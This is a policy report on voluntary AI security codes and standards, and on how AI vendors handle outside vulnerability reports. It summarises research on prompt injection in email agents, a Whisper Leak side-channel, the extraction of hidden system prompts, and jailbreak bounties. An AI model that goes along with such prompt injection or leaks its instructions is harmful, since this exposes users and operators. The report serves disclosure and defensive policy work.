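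Companies have good reasons to limit protection for researchers. Someone checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. If a company promised never to ban researchers, every abuser it caught could claim to be a researcher. The UK Code also requires controls against attacks through an API, and a company cannot switch these off for everyone who says they are testing.

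For ordinary security flaws, a company can judge people largely by what they do. A researcher who reports a leak promptly, keeps no customer data and doesn't ask for money to keep quiet behaves differently from a thief. If the company closes an account by mistake, it can restore it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, for example, excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

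Judging people afterwards works less well for tests that could reveal dangerous information, because by then an abuser may already have the instructions. Registering researchers in advance makes more sense for those tests, but the company should not decide alone who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and that they give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

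## Are developers obliged to follow the guidance, and do they?

No law requires developers to follow any of the national AI guidelines. A customer can demand compliance in a contract, and a company may comply to protect its reputation, but neither pressure seems strong so far. In 2025, more than a third of AI vendors had no public way for outsiders to report a security flaw.

### What the law requires

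The Joint Guidelines, the UK Code and the Singapore Guidelines are voluntary, although companies may have separate legal duties under rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

The ETSI standard has a more official status, because national standards bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026. The deadline applied only to those bodies. Estonia's catalogue, for example, lists ETSI's text as a national standard valid from 31 December 2025, but Estonian companies are still free to ignore it.

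A European standard can gain legal weight by becoming a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission first asks a European standards organisation to turn a law's requirements into technical specifications. It then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

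ETSI's AI standard, EN 304 223, does not appear to be a harmonised standard. In a comparison of its work with the EU's AI Act, ETSI (2025) notes that a standards organisation can publish a harmonised standard only at the EU's specific request. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act to two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI's committee on AI security had not started any work in response. The Estonian catalogue also lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223.

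The ETSI standard may well help a company prepare for the AI Act, but it does not give the company a presumption of conformity. *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's magazine, could give a different impression because it describes the standard as "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cybersecurity provisions.

The actual candidate is CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, written for Article 15(5) of the Act. That article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The draft went out for national comment in May 2026, and publication is expected in January 2027. It covers threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. None of its clause headings mentions vulnerability disclosure. It has no normative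 references, so a company could follow it without consulting ETSI's standard.

Unless the final version adds a clause on disclosure, a developer may be able to gain the presumption of conformity without a disclosure policy. There is still some time to add the clause. The Commission began citing AI standards in October 2026, starting with EN 18286 on quality management, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated the same month, says the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

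### Why the UK kept its Code voluntary

The UK's Code is voluntary, though some respondents to its 2024 consultation wanted it to be compulsory. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, about two-thirds from organisations. Of the 116 that answered the question about the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80 per cent agreed, 11 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 per cent for securing the supply chain to 90 per cent for making staff aware of threats.

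These figures show that the plan was popular with respondents, but not how many of them intended to follow the Code. They are also hard to interpret as a measure of industry opinion, because many responses came from trade bodies that each represented many companies.

Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements immediately. techUK (2024), the technology trade association, reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code on AI security, although some supported the government's plan. In its full response, techUK argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations rather than prescriptive requirements. It also pointed out that an earlier voluntary code had led to legislation, the PSTI Act, because too few companies had followed it.

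That precedent gives companies a reason to take the AI Code seriously. An AI company may decide that setting up a disclosure process now is cheaper than rushing to do it before a legal deadline.

The UK government told respondents who wanted compulsory rules that, given the support for its own plan, it would concentrate on a global standard. This only partly answers them, because some respondents supported a voluntary code as a first step but still wanted a law later. Ministers promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI systems, but in separate legislation, which would leave most of the Code's readers under no legal duty.

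Other critics worried about vagueness and cost. The government tried to address the vagueness with Sotiropoulos's guide. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question on cost, 62 per cent expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them, and 15 per cent expected none. The government noted that very few gave figures, and argued that a successful attack would cost more than good security. It did not exempt small firms from any of the requirements.

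Other requirements probably worried these organisations more than the disclosure policy did. Respondents called several principles too burdensome, including those on human oversight, supply chains, documentation and monitoring, but the government does not list this complaint under the principle that contains the disclosure policy. A small company can adapt the NCSC's sample policy in an afternoon, but answering the vulnerability reports it then receives takes much more work, especially if many are wrong.

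### Contracts and reputation

A contract can make a voluntary code binding between two companies. The UK government recommends in provision 2.7 that organisations ensure their outside providers follow the Code. A hospital could make this a term of its contract with the supplier of its appointments chatbot. If the supplier never published a disclosure policy, the hospital could claim a breach of contract, even though no regulator could punish the supplier for ignoring the Code. The supplier should in turn check its own providers, so the requirement could extend to the company that makes the underlying model.

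In practice, few customers check their suppliers. The UK's *Government response to the call for views on the code of practice* for software vendors cites a survey in which only 11 per cent of businesses assessed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. A small retailer that pays to use a language model also has little bargaining power. It usually has to accept the model company's standard terms and is unlikely to get a clause about the Code added.

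Large buyers, especially governments, have more influence. Some respondents to the AI consultation asked the UK government to promote the Code through public procurement, and some wanted a certification scheme. The government committed to neither, saying only that it was working with procurement officials and continuing discussions with the certification industry. Certifiers would also need an agreed test, and ETSI does not yet appear to have published its conformance specification. Insurers could easily ask applicants for a link to their disclosure policy, but the government's response does not mention insurers.

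HackerOne, which sells vulnerability disclosure services, says the ETSI standard is not itself a requirement but expects it to influence regulators, audits and procurement. This is plausible, since buyers often copy existing standards into their questionnaires, but HackerOne would benefit if it happened.

The remaining pressure on developers to follow the guidance is reputational. The UK government argues that AI companies can use compliance to stand out from their competitors. A disclosure policy suits this purpose better than most security measures because customers can see whether a company has one. But most customers choose a chatbot for its capabilities and price, and they are unlikely to look for a disclosure policy until something goes wrong.

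### How many AI vendors have a disclosure policy

The best evidence on policies comes from Piao and colleagues. They took 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, compiled for nine AI-related categories. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, searched three bug bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site. Their data run to August 2025.

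| Arrangement for outside reports | Share of 264 vendors |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty, which pays for valid reports | 40 per cent |
| Disclosure policy without payment | 16 per cent |
| Only a contact address or similar channel | 8 per cent |
| Nothing found | 36 per cent |

The UK Code requires a published policy, and an email address alone hardly counts as one. Ten vendors also ran private programmes whose terms only invited researchers could see. Excluding these two groups, about half the vendors had published something that would clearly meet the requirement.

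Companies that make models did much better than the rest. Only 8 per cent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

Only 18 per cent of all vendors mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies, and some did so only to exclude them. Among model providers the share was 48 per cent. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. The makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, had no such mention in their policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code of their choice. The 18 per cent therefore measures how many vendors state a position on AI flaws, and the share willing to fix them is probably higher.

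Promises about response times were also uncommon, with only about a quarter of the 264 vendors making one. They appeared in 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 31 per cent of the others. They ranged from "within 90 days" to a reply "as soon as possible", which is hard to hold a vendor to. Most vendors therefore fell short of Sotiropoulos's advice to publish timelines for both acknowledging and resolving reports.

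The study covers what companies publish, so it cannot show whether anyone reads the vulnerability reports they receive. It also leaves out many organisations that need a policy under the UK Code, because Piao and colleagues excluded companies that merely install a chatbot on their websites. Gartner's lists may also favour established products. If the study had included every retailer, council and clinic with a chatbot, the share with a suitable policy would probably have been lower.

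### Whether companies answer reports

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) provides a rough test of how companies respond to vulnerability reports. Researchers told 67 vendors about prompt injection flaws in AI agents that handle email, and only 22 acknowledged the report. They were all four makers of agent frameworks, the toolkits on which others build, and just 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out, and the researchers withheld the identifiers to keep attackers from using them to find targets.

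NCSC and CISA wrote the Joint Guidelines mainly for companies such as the makers of finished applications. The low response rate among these makers suggests that many of them have not seen the advice to keep lines of communication open, or have not acted on it.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect signs such as the size and timing of encrypted messages. The researchers notified 28 model providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral AI by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers named the four companies that acted but not the others, which was courteous but also spared those companies bad publicity that might have persuaded them to act.

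*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a smaller test that got a better response. Researchers told six platforms that attackers could extract the hidden instructions of applications built on them, and all six promptly acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four gave no formal rating. None of the six had an effective standard remedy, so a quick fix was not assured.

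The four companies named in *Whisper Leak* took roughly two to four months to repair the flaw, which is similar to repair times for ordinary software. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws and gives suppliers 120 days to fix them. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days for the flaws that suppliers fixed. But the four companies were the ones that acted, and they did not have to retrain a model, so their repair times do not show that AI companies in general repair flaws as quickly as other software suppliers.

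None of these papers compares vendors with and without a disclosure policy, so they cannot show whether having one leads to better responses. Researchers also have to know that a reporting channel exists before they can use it. Many of the AI flaw researchers Longpre and colleagues talked to were unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Six developers compared

The largest developers all have some way to report a flaw, but they treat flaws in models differently. The table describes their policies as of August 2025, based on findings by Piao and colleagues. The last column and the details of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forms come from a survey by Longpre and colleagues, published in June 2026. The table includes Huawei as a Chinese developer that has released open-weight models.

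| Developer | Where to report | Treatment of model flaws | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Form on HackerOne; anonymous reports allowed | Actively seeks reports on model safety; bounty for safeguard bypasses | Yes |
| OpenAI | Form on Bugcrowd for security flaws; separate form for harmful content | Excludes model safety issues from its main bounty; accepts them through other channels, without a reward | Yes for security flaws, no for harmful content |
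| Google | Its own AI vulnerability form; separate channel for abuse | Accepts model theft and three of four types of prompt attack; excludes jailbreaks | Yes |
| Microsoft | Its own security response centre | Accepts model theft and inputs that cause highly unexpected outputs; has a severity scale for AI | Not surveyed |
| Meta | Its own bug bounty | Gives much attention to model theft and adversarial inputs; excludes flaws that researchers cannot reproduce consistently | Not surveyed |
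| Huawei | General vulnerability policy | Does not mention AI flaws | Not surveyed |

Companies revise their policies often, so some of these entries may be out of date. Microsoft made more AI-related changes than any other vendor in the study, mostly to its rewards.

OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Google made a similar argument about jailbreaks, adding that a jailbreak only affects the user's own session. That last point is fair when a user makes a chatbot swear, but less convincing when the user obtains instructions that could hurt other people. By contrast, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for bypasses, which suggests that a company can handle such reports even if it cannot fix every weakness they reveal.

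Meta's rule is understandable, since its engineers need to see a problem before they can fix it. But the rule could exclude a flaw that appears in one attempt out of 50. If millions of people use the product, such a flaw could still expose thousands of them.

Allowing the person who finds a vulnerability to publish it is also different from the company issuing its own advisory. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive, and the wording of the Joint Guidelines allows developers not to disclose them.

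### Whether the guidance made a difference

AI companies have paid more attention to disclosure since the first guidelines appeared, but it is hard to tell how much the guidelines contributed. Piao and colleagues used archived web pages and the change logs of bug bounty platforms to trace 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies made changes in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

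The timing is only weak evidence that the guidance led companies to change their policies. NCSC and CISA published the Joint Guidelines in late 2023, more than three years after Asana, which makes work management software, agreed to consider reports of prompt injection. The sharp rise in 2024 came after the guidelines, but also after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, rapid growth in AI products, and widespread publicity about jailbreaks and prompt injection. Any of these could have led a company to update its policy.

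The companies' own explanations suggest other influences. Three of the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports said they followed international or government-backed frameworks. Piao and colleagues give two examples, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in the US and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. Both ask companies to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Neither is more binding than the Joint Guidelines, but leading AI companies publicly signed up to the US commitments, so breaking them would be more embarrassing.

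The data end seven months after the UK government published its Code and four months before ETSI adopted the European Standard, so it is too early to judge the effect of either. Researchers could repeat the survey and compare companies that say they follow the Code with similar companies that don't. They would also need to send some vulnerability reports to see which companies respond.
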